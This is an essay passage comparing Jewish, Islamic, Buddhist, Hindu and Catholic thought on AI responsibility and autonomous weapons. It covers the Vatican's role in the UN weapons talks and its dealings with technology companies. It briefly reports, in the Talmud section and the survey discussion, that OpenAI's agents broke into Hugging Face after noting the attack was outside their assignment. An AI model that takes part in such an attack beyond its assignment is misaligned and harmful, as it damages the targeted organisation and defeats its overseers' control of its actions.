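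Ravina's and Rav Sama's tests would give different answers for a machine that could really refuse. Ravina's would still hold the sender liable, because God gave the commandments to human beings. Rav Sama's would release the sender, and the machine would not be guilty either, since it had no duty to break. Nobody would answer for the death, so the responsibility gap already appears in a text some fifteen centuries old. OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and then joined in. Whether they could have refused matters under Rav Sama's test but not under Ravina's. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century authority for Ashkenazi Jews, sided with Ravina, which is the safer choice for a society whose machines are becoming more independent.

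Other passages complicate this conclusion. Under the Mishnah, the older code on which the Talmud comments, a man who sends fire by a child and burns someone's property is liable in heaven's court but doesn't have to pay in a human one. An arms company's lawyer could argue that an unpredictable machine is more like a child than a courtyard. But one opinion in the Talmud limits this exemption to a glowing coal, which the child must fan before it can do harm. Under that opinion, the man is liable if he hands over a live flame, and an armed drone is closer to a live flame than to a coal.

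The Talmud also records a dissent on murder by Shammai, who held that a man who sends a killer is himself liable. He cited King David, who arranged for Uriah to die in battle. The Bible says that David killed Uriah "with the sword of the Ammonites".

Rabbi Daniel Nevins applied this body of law to AI in a ruling that the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), he takes seriously the argument that using machines might be "arguably mandatory" if they came to act more morally than soldiers. But he concludes, as he writes in a later summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, that a human being must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

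Secular law reaches much the same conclusion. Public Discourse compares AI to a golem, the clay man of Jewish legend who cannot speak, and notes that American common law also does not treat a computer program as an agent. The Jewish sources mainly offer a well-developed way of arguing about future machines, rather than a new answer about present ones.

Religious traditions don't settle whether a state may build autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025) argues from Jewish ethics that a machine unable to recognise human worth treats the people it kills as objects. *Defensive Autonomous Weapon Systems, Humanitarian Intervention, and the Golem of Prague* uses the legend of a golem who protected Prague's Jews to discuss weapons that only defend. Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare* treats such variety as normal because Jewish ethics draws on several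 values, including the image of God and the wrongness of illicit bloodshed. A writer who gives more weight to self-defence will be more willing to accept defensive weapons.

### Accountable persons in Islamic law

Sunni Islam has no central religious authority, so Muslim jurists usually extend established principles to new cases by analogy. One such principle concerns the *mukallaf*, an adult of sound mind who is answerable to God for obeying the law. A machine is not a *mukallaf*, so it can't sin or take over a commander's duty.

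Under the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which drew on the Hanafi school of Islamic law, someone who causes harm directly must pay damages even if he meant no harm, while someone who causes it indirectly must pay only if he acted deliberately or wrongfully. An owner generally owes nothing for what his animal does of its own accord, unless he was at fault.

A jurist would therefore have to decide whether an autonomous drone is more like an arrow or an animal. If it is like an arrow, the commander is the direct doer and must compensate the families of farmers it kills by mistake, however careful he was. If it is like an animal, he pays only if he was careless. The more a drone decides for itself, the more it seems like an animal, and the less the families can claim. A government could avoid this result by making the state pay in every case.

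Muslim scholars also judge new questions by the purposes of the law. In the early twelfth century al-Ghazali listed five: protecting religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. A weapon would help protect life if it spared civilians but endanger it if it made wars easier to start. Scholars who agreed about the purposes could therefore still disagree about a drone because they expected different effects.

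Limits on the means of war don't depend on effects in the same way. Tradition reports that Abu Bakr, the first caliph, told his army not to kill women, children or the old, and not to cut down fruit trees. According to another report, Muhammad forbade burning enemies because only God may punish with fire. An opponent of autonomous weapons could argue by analogy that some ways of killing are not for people to use, however well they work. A supporter could answer that many classical jurists allowed armies to bombard a fortress with catapults, although the stones might hit women and children inside. Those jurists cited a report that Muhammad had used a catapult at Ta'if. Neither argument permits an army to aim at civilians or shift the blame to a machine.

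### Buddhist ethics without a soul

Buddhism teaches that a person is a changing series of bodily and mental processes with no permanent soul, so a Buddhist can't object that a machine lacks one. Buddhists do consider human birth precious because it offers a good chance of awakening, and the monks' code punishes killing a human more severely than killing an animal. But the precept against killing protects every being that can suffer. It would therefore protect a machine that could suffer, whereas Leo's distinction between persons and tools would not.

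For judging an act, intention matters most. In an early discourse the Buddha identifies intention with karma, the moral force of an action. Later commentators in the Theravada tradition list five conditions for an act of killing:

1. There is a living being.
2. The killer knows that it is alive.
3. He intends to kill it.
4. He makes an effort to do so.
5. The being dies as a result.

A drone without a mind doesn't know or intend anything, so the act belongs to whoever sent it. A commander who launches a weapon at whatever matches a target profile might protest that he had no particular victim in mind, but his act is very close to a case in the Buddhist monks' code. If a monk digs a pit intending that whoever falls in should die, and someone falls in and dies, he has committed one of the gravest offences and can no longer be a monk.

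In strict Buddhist ethics, it therefore matters much less whether the dead were soldiers or farmers. The law of war permits killing the soldiers and treats killing the farmers as a possible crime, but the commander intended to kill in both cases. This makes strict Buddhist ethics harder on ordinary war than Leo or the evangelicals are, and gives it less reason to single out autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin's point that robots feel no anger wouldn't help much either, since the people who build and send them may be very angry.

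Buddhists have found exceptions to the rule against killing. In a Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain kills a robber who is about to murder five hundred merchants. He acts partly out of compassion for the robber, who would otherwise suffer terribly for the crime in later lives, and accepts that he may go to hell for it. The story is poor support for autonomous weapons because the captain is justified by his compassion, which a machine doesn't have. Buddhist institutions have also supported wars for less noble reasons, as when many Japanese Zen leaders backed their country's campaigns in the 1930s and 1940s.

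### Hindu texts and the danger of speaking for religion

One episode in the *Mahabharata*, the ancient Indian epic, applies well to autonomous weapons. The defeated warrior Ashvatthama releases a weapon that threatens the whole world, and his enemy Arjuna releases another to stop it. When two sages intervene, Arjuna calls his weapon back. Ashvatthama doesn't know how to recall his, so he turns it on the unborn children of Arjuna's family. The god Krishna condemns him to wander the earth alone for three thousand years.

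The same epic also contains the *Bhagavad Gita*, in which Arjuna doesn't want to fight his relatives and Krishna tells him to do his duty as a warrior without attachment to the results. A general could quote that to a reluctant drone operator, so the epic as a whole isn't a clear Hindu case against weapons that people can't recall. Gandhi read the battle as a struggle within the soul and drew nonviolence from it, while the Indian nationalist B. G. Tilak found in the *Gita* a duty to act that could include force.

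Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, warn against presenting one such reading as what the religion teaches. They interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus about chatbots that explain scripture or speak as gods. Some found the chatbots useful. A 52-year-old woman who knew little about the scriptures, for example, asked for verses that applied to stress at work. But participants also complained that the systems reduced a religion of many schools, regions and castes to a single answer. Major schools of Hindu philosophy disagree even about how the self relates to ultimate reality.

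Das and colleagues want chatbots to show disagreement and admit their limits. They did not study weapons or loss of control, and a study of 15 people can't represent Bangladesh's roughly 13 million Hindus, let alone India's. Their warning against treating one tradition's interpretation as "religion-as-such" still applies well beyond chatbots. A government would make the same mistake if it consulted only the Vatican and then claimed to have heard "the religious view" of AI.

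Texts also show what believers could argue about AI, but not what most of them think. Fenton and Shannahan set out to interview at least 30 to 40 leaders from Britain's six major faiths, partly to learn how doctrine and culture shape attitudes to AI. Similar research could show whether Muslim and Buddhist engineers approach the same system differently.

### Shared ground, conflict and secular disagreement

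All these traditions have strong reasons to deny that a present-day machine can take the blame for a human being. Christians cite God's judgement, jurists cite the limits of agency or accountability, and Buddhists cite intention. Most of the traditions also restrict whom an army may kill. In October 2025, Jews and Christians who met at the Vatican's invitation issued a joint statement with five requirements for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. Most of these could also appear in a technology company's principles. The text quoted by Patheos is more specific in places. For example, it rejects AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners and religious authorities.

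The traditions also disagree. Leo and the evangelicals give humans a unique standing that Buddhist ethics doesn't rely on. The evangelicals accept some lethal uses of AI that Leo appears to forbid, and a strict Buddhist objects to the killing whether or not a machine does it. Under Rav Sama's test, the maker of a sufficiently independent machine might not be responsible for what it does, while the 2019 evangelicals say that no AI "that will ever be created" can take over human responsibility.

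The charge that religious sources can support any answer is therefore too strong. None of them offers much support to a general who blames his drone for a massacre. The charge is much closer to the truth when the question is how fast to develop AI, whether to make a treaty with China or who should inspect the companies. Thiel, Leo and the letter's signatories read the same Bible and disagree on all three questions, and their reasons are mostly predictions about governments and firms.

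Secular thinkers disagree about as much, and often over the same questions. A utilitarian would send an autonomous weapon that kills five civilians rather than a human crew that kills ten, while Christof Heyns argued that dignity might forbid it. Arkin thinks robots could make war more humane, but Peter Asaro wants to ban autonomous weapons. Secular AI researchers disagree about whether the risk of human extinction deserves serious attention. Libertarians and social democrats were arguing about regulation long before Thiel linked it to the Antichrist.

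Religious disagreements differ from others in how people can resolve them. A philosopher may drop a premise that leads to a terrible conclusion, but a rabbi can't drop the Talmud and a pope can't drop the Gospels. They have to reinterpret, which is slow and sometimes evasive. Critics can also hold religious thinkers to their sources, as Thiel's critics do with Solovyov and Benedict. Disagreements are harder to resolve when someone turns a policy dispute into a battle with ultimate evil. A libertarian who opposes an AI treaty because of taxes might accept one that didn't raise them. As Lichtenberg observes, someone who thinks the negotiators are serving the Antichrist has no reason to discuss the terms.

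## Have religious interventions changed policy, companies or opinion?

A religious argument about AI can be sound and still change nothing. Religious bodies get attention and access, since newspapers around the world report what a pope says about machines, and diplomats and executives agree to meet religious leaders. Effect is harder to show, because it requires that somebody decided differently as a result. For example, a bishop who advises a company to do what it had already planned has not changed its decision.

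### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons provide the longest record to examine. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts landmines and similar arms. Members decide by consensus, which allows even one country to block what a majority wants (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The Holy See is a full member, so it formally has the same veto as Russia.

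In a November 2013 statement to the members, Tomasi (2013), then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, said that autonomous weapons and drones raised questions of "grave ethical concern". He went further at the first expert meeting the following May, where, according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), he said that following the laws of war would not make up for these weapons' lack of necessary human qualities.

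Many critics of autonomous weapons say that today's machines can't apply the laws of war reliably. The legal scholar Diego Mauri points out in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that, of the 30 states seeking a ban, the Holy See was one of the few to ask first whether people may remove themselves from such decisions at all. In a ten-page paper in 2015, the Holy See's diplomats argued that only human beings can break the letter of a rule to protect its spirit.

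A year later they proposed a definition of human control with three conditions. A supervisor must at least be able to call off the mission, the operator must have a thorough knowledge of everything the machine might do, and the surroundings must be fully known and limited. A drone that searches a valley for trucks would fail the last condition if farmers might drive through. The standard is demanding and much more definite than most of what critics complain about in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

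Mauri also suggests that the moral objection could count in law through the Martens Clause, proposed in 1899. In cases that the laws of war don't mention, the clause still protects people under the "laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Mauri thinks the Holy See is well placed to argue from this clause. But he concedes that the Holy See's point about mercy has at best moral weight, because the law doesn't require soldiers to spare a legitimate target.

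The talks moved slowly. In December 2021, the Holy See was disappointed at how little the experts had done to start treaty negotiations (Zengarini, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, 2021). In August 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero repeated to the experts Pope Francis's call for a ban (CBCEW, *Holy See*, 2024). At the UN in New York in October 2025, the Holy See urged every country to support the Secretary-General's aim of a treaty by 2026 (Holy See, 2025).

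Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Vatican made its appeal in February 2026, while American policy was to speed up military AI, including autonomous weapons.

### Leo's appeal and the Review Conference

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told participants in a conference on the future of AI that he was uneasy that so little had happened on international oversight of the technology. He also said that a person whose name goes on a target list or into a border-control database risks becoming a mere data point. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, organised the conference with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that also published the evangelical letter to President Trump.

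Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that Pope Leo encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". Leo also opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it could leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity".

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and the Holy See submitted a position paper that Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) dates to 19 November. The Holy See asked for a binding agreement and a moratorium until states reached one. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the moratorium would cover development and use, with a clear prohibition on weapons that target people or are likely to kill them by accident. Its diplomats also warned that the algorithms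 of opposing armies could react to each other in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the treaty proposal. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, but it is detailed. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the day on the Holy See's paper, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that states haven't agreed. The majority then gave way in stages:

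1. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that almost nobody could explain.
2. This became a plain "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol.
3. The presumption disappeared.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
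5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first and the second had gone.

Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

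The Holy See therefore got neither the moratorium nor the treaty negotiations it wanted, and nothing suggests that Leo's appeal moved Russia or the United States. But under a consensus rule, the outcome is a poor measure of how many states the Holy See persuaded. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and the final text could have been the same even if the Holy See had persuaded 30 of them by itself.

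The list of supporters hints at Catholic influence. JURIST names seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All but New Zealand are historically Catholic. Half of the 30 states that wanted a ban in 2020 were in Latin America.

Latin American governments may have had other reasons to support the ban. They have supported disarmament for decades, and in 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Few of them have large arms industries to protect. Algeria and Pakistan also wanted the ban, and the Vatican is unlikely to have persuaded them. Showing that the Vatican changed a government's position would require evidence such as a cabinet memo or a diplomat's account of a meeting.

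### What the Church added to the UN and Red Cross appeals

Secular officials evidently see autonomous weapons as a moral problem without needing a pope to say so. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, made a joint appeal to the same conference for a legally binding instrument, which they had also called for three years earlier. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Silverman quotes this warning beside Leo's words.

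The Red Cross called for its treaty in May 2021, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), and the Holy See's 2026 paper proposes nearly the same bans.

The Church took its position early. The Holy See submitted a paper called "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" in April 2016, two years before Guterres began urging states to ban weapons that attack people by themselves and five years before the Red Cross called for a treaty. Human Rights Watch had published its case against "killer robots" even earlier, in 2012. Being early doesn't show that the Church had influence, and the Red Cross could have reached the same view unaided, since it has its own lawyers and long experience of war.

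The Vatican's requests go beyond the joint appeal by including the moratorium and an international organisation for AI. The UN investigator Christof Heyns had already recommended national moratoriums in 2013. Vatican diplomats first proposed the organisation in 2021 and have now revived the idea, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The paper also says that judging proportionality, or telling soldiers from civilians, takes human virtues that no machine can replace.

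This last argument could matter in the next two years, for example if the experts draft a rule that permits weapons to target people once tests show that the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Governments that objected only to unreliable machines would have little reason left to object, but the Holy See would still object. If the rule failed and delegates gave the Vatican's reason for rejecting it, that would be much better evidence of religious influence on policy than anything so far.

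Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The Vatican has helped states do this before. When talks on cluster bombs stalled in the same convention, Norway began separate negotiations in 2007, and the Holy See was part of the small group of states that organised them. The resulting 2008 treaty bans the weapons, and more than a hundred countries have joined it. This is probably the strongest modern example of Vatican diplomacy helping to limit weapons. But Norway led the work, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

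### Meetings and pledges with technology companies

Since 2016 the Vatican has brought technology executives and engineers to Rome each year for the Minerva Dialogues, private discussions with theologians and philosophers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has taken part. Because participants speak in confidence, outsiders can't compare what executives heard in Rome with what they did afterwards.

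The more visible changes are on the Church's side. Francis addressed the group in March 2023, and that December he called for a binding international treaty on AI. After seven years of conversation with the industry, he evidently still thought it should not be left to regulate itself. Vatican officials presumably also learned a lot about how the technology works. The executives got a papal audience and a reputation for taking ethics seriously, which is useful to a company that hopes to avoid regulation.

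The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, publicly committing themselves to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Cisco joined in 2024, as did representatives of several Asian religions at a ceremony in Hiroshima. The document doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

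Microsoft had already published six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They match the Rome Call's principles almost one for one. The company's pledge to the Vatican therefore mostly repeated what it had already promised its customers, and is unlikely to change much.

The protests after a policeman killed George Floyd, together with years of research on racial bias in facial recognition, explain three companies' decisions to restrict the technology in June 2020 better than the Rome Call does. The Call singles out facial recognition as a technology that may threaten human rights and needs regulation. Less than four months later, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. Those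 two decisions look like effects of the Call, which both companies had signed, but Amazon, which hadn't signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week.

The signatories may still have gained from the Rome Call in other ways. An employee who objects to a product can quote a public promise to her managers, and a reporter can ask why the company broke it. Through the pledge, the Church formed relationships with other faiths and with companies it had no power over. The risk is that a company displays the Pope's approval without giving anything up for it.

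### Anthropic and the clergy

Anthropic's connection with the Church is closer and more recent. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for its model Claude, a document it uses in training that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It thanked outside readers for their comments, including Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest who used to work in the technology industry, and Bishop Paul Tighe, the Vatican official who has done much to run the Minerva Dialogues. The Washington Post reported in April that about 15 Christian leaders had since spent two days at the company's headquarters. They discussed topics including how Claude should answer grieving people and what attitude it should have to being shut down.

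This is the most direct route yet from religious advice to the behaviour of an AI system. If a priest persuades the writers to change a sentence about grief, the change could affect what millions of grieving people read. Priests also know things about grief that engineers may not, because they regularly sit with bereaved families. But an acknowledgement shows only that somebody read a draft and commented. Measuring the effect would require comparing drafts from before and after the comments, or training two versions of the model and giving both the same questions.

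The consultation is also in tension with Leo's complaint that a few people choose the values of AI systems. Adding two clergymen to the readers slightly widens the group, but the company still chooses whom to ask and which advice to follow.

In May, Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies what happens inside neural networks, spoke at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His presence gave the Church a witness from inside the industry who could confirm that the worry about poorly understood machines has a real basis. Anthropic benefited even more from the platform, because it was in court at the time over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fourteen Catholic scholars had already filed a brief supporting the company in that case.

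Olah's appearance can't explain those refusals, because Anthropic's chief executive had given his final answer in February. There is also little sign that sharing a stage with cardinals slowed the company down. Silverman reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Anthropic answered that it has been open about the risks and has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and one resignation doesn't prove Coxon right.

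The Future of Life Institute wanted a ban on autonomous weapons long before it organised a conference with the Vatican, and the event let it present that cause to the Pope 17 days before the Geneva meeting opened. Pope Leo gained technical expertise and didn't have to change his mind, since the Holy See had opposed these weapons since before the institute existed in its present form.

### What *Laudato Si'* did to opinion on climate change

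To learn whether Leo's encyclical changed minds about AI, pollsters would need to ask the same questions before and after its release in May 2026. Barna's survey of November 2025, in which 57 per cent of practising Christians called AI a threat, could serve as a baseline. A higher figure now wouldn't show that the encyclical caused the change, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after its release and frightened people of every religion. Pollsters would also have to show that opinion moved further among Catholics, or among people who had heard of the encyclical, than among everyone else.

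Nan Li and colleagues (2016) studied whether *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis published in June 2015, changed American opinion. They interviewed 2,755 adults by telephone, including more than 700 Catholics, about half of them shortly before publication and the rest shortly after. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents had heard of the encyclical, and those who had were not more concerned about climate change overall. Awareness of it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives.

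Li and colleagues concluded that the Pope's message on climate change had backfired with conservatives, including conservative Catholics, who defended their views by giving him less credibility on the subject. This may be right, but the study can't prove it because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. Conservatives who follow the news closely tend to be more sceptical about climate change than those who don't, and they would also have been more likely to hear about the encyclical.

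Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason and Yale universities (2015) found more encouraging results when they surveyed a national sample in the spring and about 900 of the same people again in the autumn. In the autumn, 17 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Catholics said the Pope had influenced their views on global warming. The proportion of Catholics who thought global warming was happening had risen by about 10 points, compared with 4 points among Americans as a whole.

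Surveying the same people twice is a better design than surveying two different groups. But Francis visited the United States in September, between the two rounds, so the visit may have mattered more than the letter. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who already agreed with a popular Pope may gladly credit him with shaping their views.

Separating the Pope's influence from that of other news requires an experiment. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) showed a random half of 1,212 American adults a picture of Pope Francis before asking them about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. This counts against the idea that a pope always provokes conservatives. But the researchers measured the effect within minutes, and it may not last until an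 election.

The studies are compatible, because a reminder of a respected figure can make a problem seem more like a moral issue for a while, but people who follow politics also learn which side the figure seems to be on. They suggest that the encyclical had small effects that varied with people's politics, and give no reason to think it transformed Catholic opinion.

Many American Catholics probably never heard about climate change in church. Sabrina Danielsen and colleagues (2021) examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan newspapers between June 2014 and June 2019. Only 93, less than one per cent, mentioned climate change. Churches are unusual in being able to reach people every week, but that has no effect on an issue their local leaders decline to discuss.

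AI might be an easier subject than climate change, on which opinion had split along party lines years before Francis wrote. Barna found practising Christians exactly as worried about AI as the country as a whole. That advantage may not last, because Leo has already clashed with the White House over war. If Republicans come to see AI regulation as a cause the Pope supports and the President opposes, conservative Catholics will face the same pressure as in 2015.

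### The crossbow ban of 1139

The Church has tried to limit weapons by its own authority before. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under Pope Innocent II, condemned the "deadly art" of crossbowmen and archers as hateful to God. It forbade anyone to use it against Christians, on pain of anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church. The rule said nothing about using it against Muslims or pagans, so it protected fellow believers and not human beings as such. (Some historians think the bishops had shooting contests in mind rather than war.)

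The Second Lateran Council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but Christian armies kept using them against each other. Church lawyers kept the canon in their collections, but some of them read it as allowing the weapon in a just war, and kings generally considered their own wars just. Crossbowmen became some of the best-paid soldiers in Europe, and popes employed them too. Richard I of England died in 1199 of a crossbow wound he received while besieging a castle in France.

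A ruler who obeyed the crossbow ban would have given his enemies an advantage, and nobody could check whether they were obeying it too. Autonomous weapons pose the same problem, since inspectors can't easily tell whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire. But the crossbow ban is almost no help in predicting whether a modern ban would work, because medieval Europe had no inspectors, standing international courts or chemical weapons treaty to learn from. Modern states have agreed to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and most have complied.

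### The American bishops on nuclear deterrence

The American Catholic bishops approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter on nuclear weapons, by 238 votes to 9 in May 1983. They condemned attacks on cities and rejected the first use of nuclear weapons. They accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament, and called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.

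The bishops had published drafts and held hearings for two years. Officials in the Reagan administration testified and wrote to them to argue for changes, which suggests they expected the document to have some influence. Its effect on policy was much smaller. The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution the day after the bishops voted, but it wasn't binding, and members had been debating it since March. Three weeks later the House released money for test flights of the MX, a missile of the kind the bishops had warned against. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe that November.

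Opinion may have moved more. The sociologist and priest Andrew Greeley compared national surveys from 1983 and 1984 and found that the share of Catholics who thought the country was spending too much on arms had risen from 32 to 54 per cent, while the share of Protestants had barely changed. The comparison is useful because Protestants had seen the same news and television film about nuclear war. But a national survey includes at most a few hundred Catholics, so chance could account for part of the rise, and scholars have disputed how large the shift was and how long it lasted.

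If Greeley was even half right, the bishops' letter had more effect than *Laudato Si'*. One plausible reason is that the bishops argued over their letter in public long enough for parishes and newspapers to discuss it, whereas many of their successors hardly mentioned the Pope's letter on the environment. A church that wants to be heard on AI might therefore benefit from a long public debate before it publishes, though two letters are too few to establish this.

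The comparison has other limits. Governments owned every nuclear weapon, and nobody wanted to use one, whereas private companies build AI and hundreds of millions of people enjoy using it. The bishops were also addressing voters in one democracy, about a quarter of them Catholic. Their experience is a better guide to how Congress might respond to a campaign about AI than to international talks in which Russia can reject the word "negotiate".
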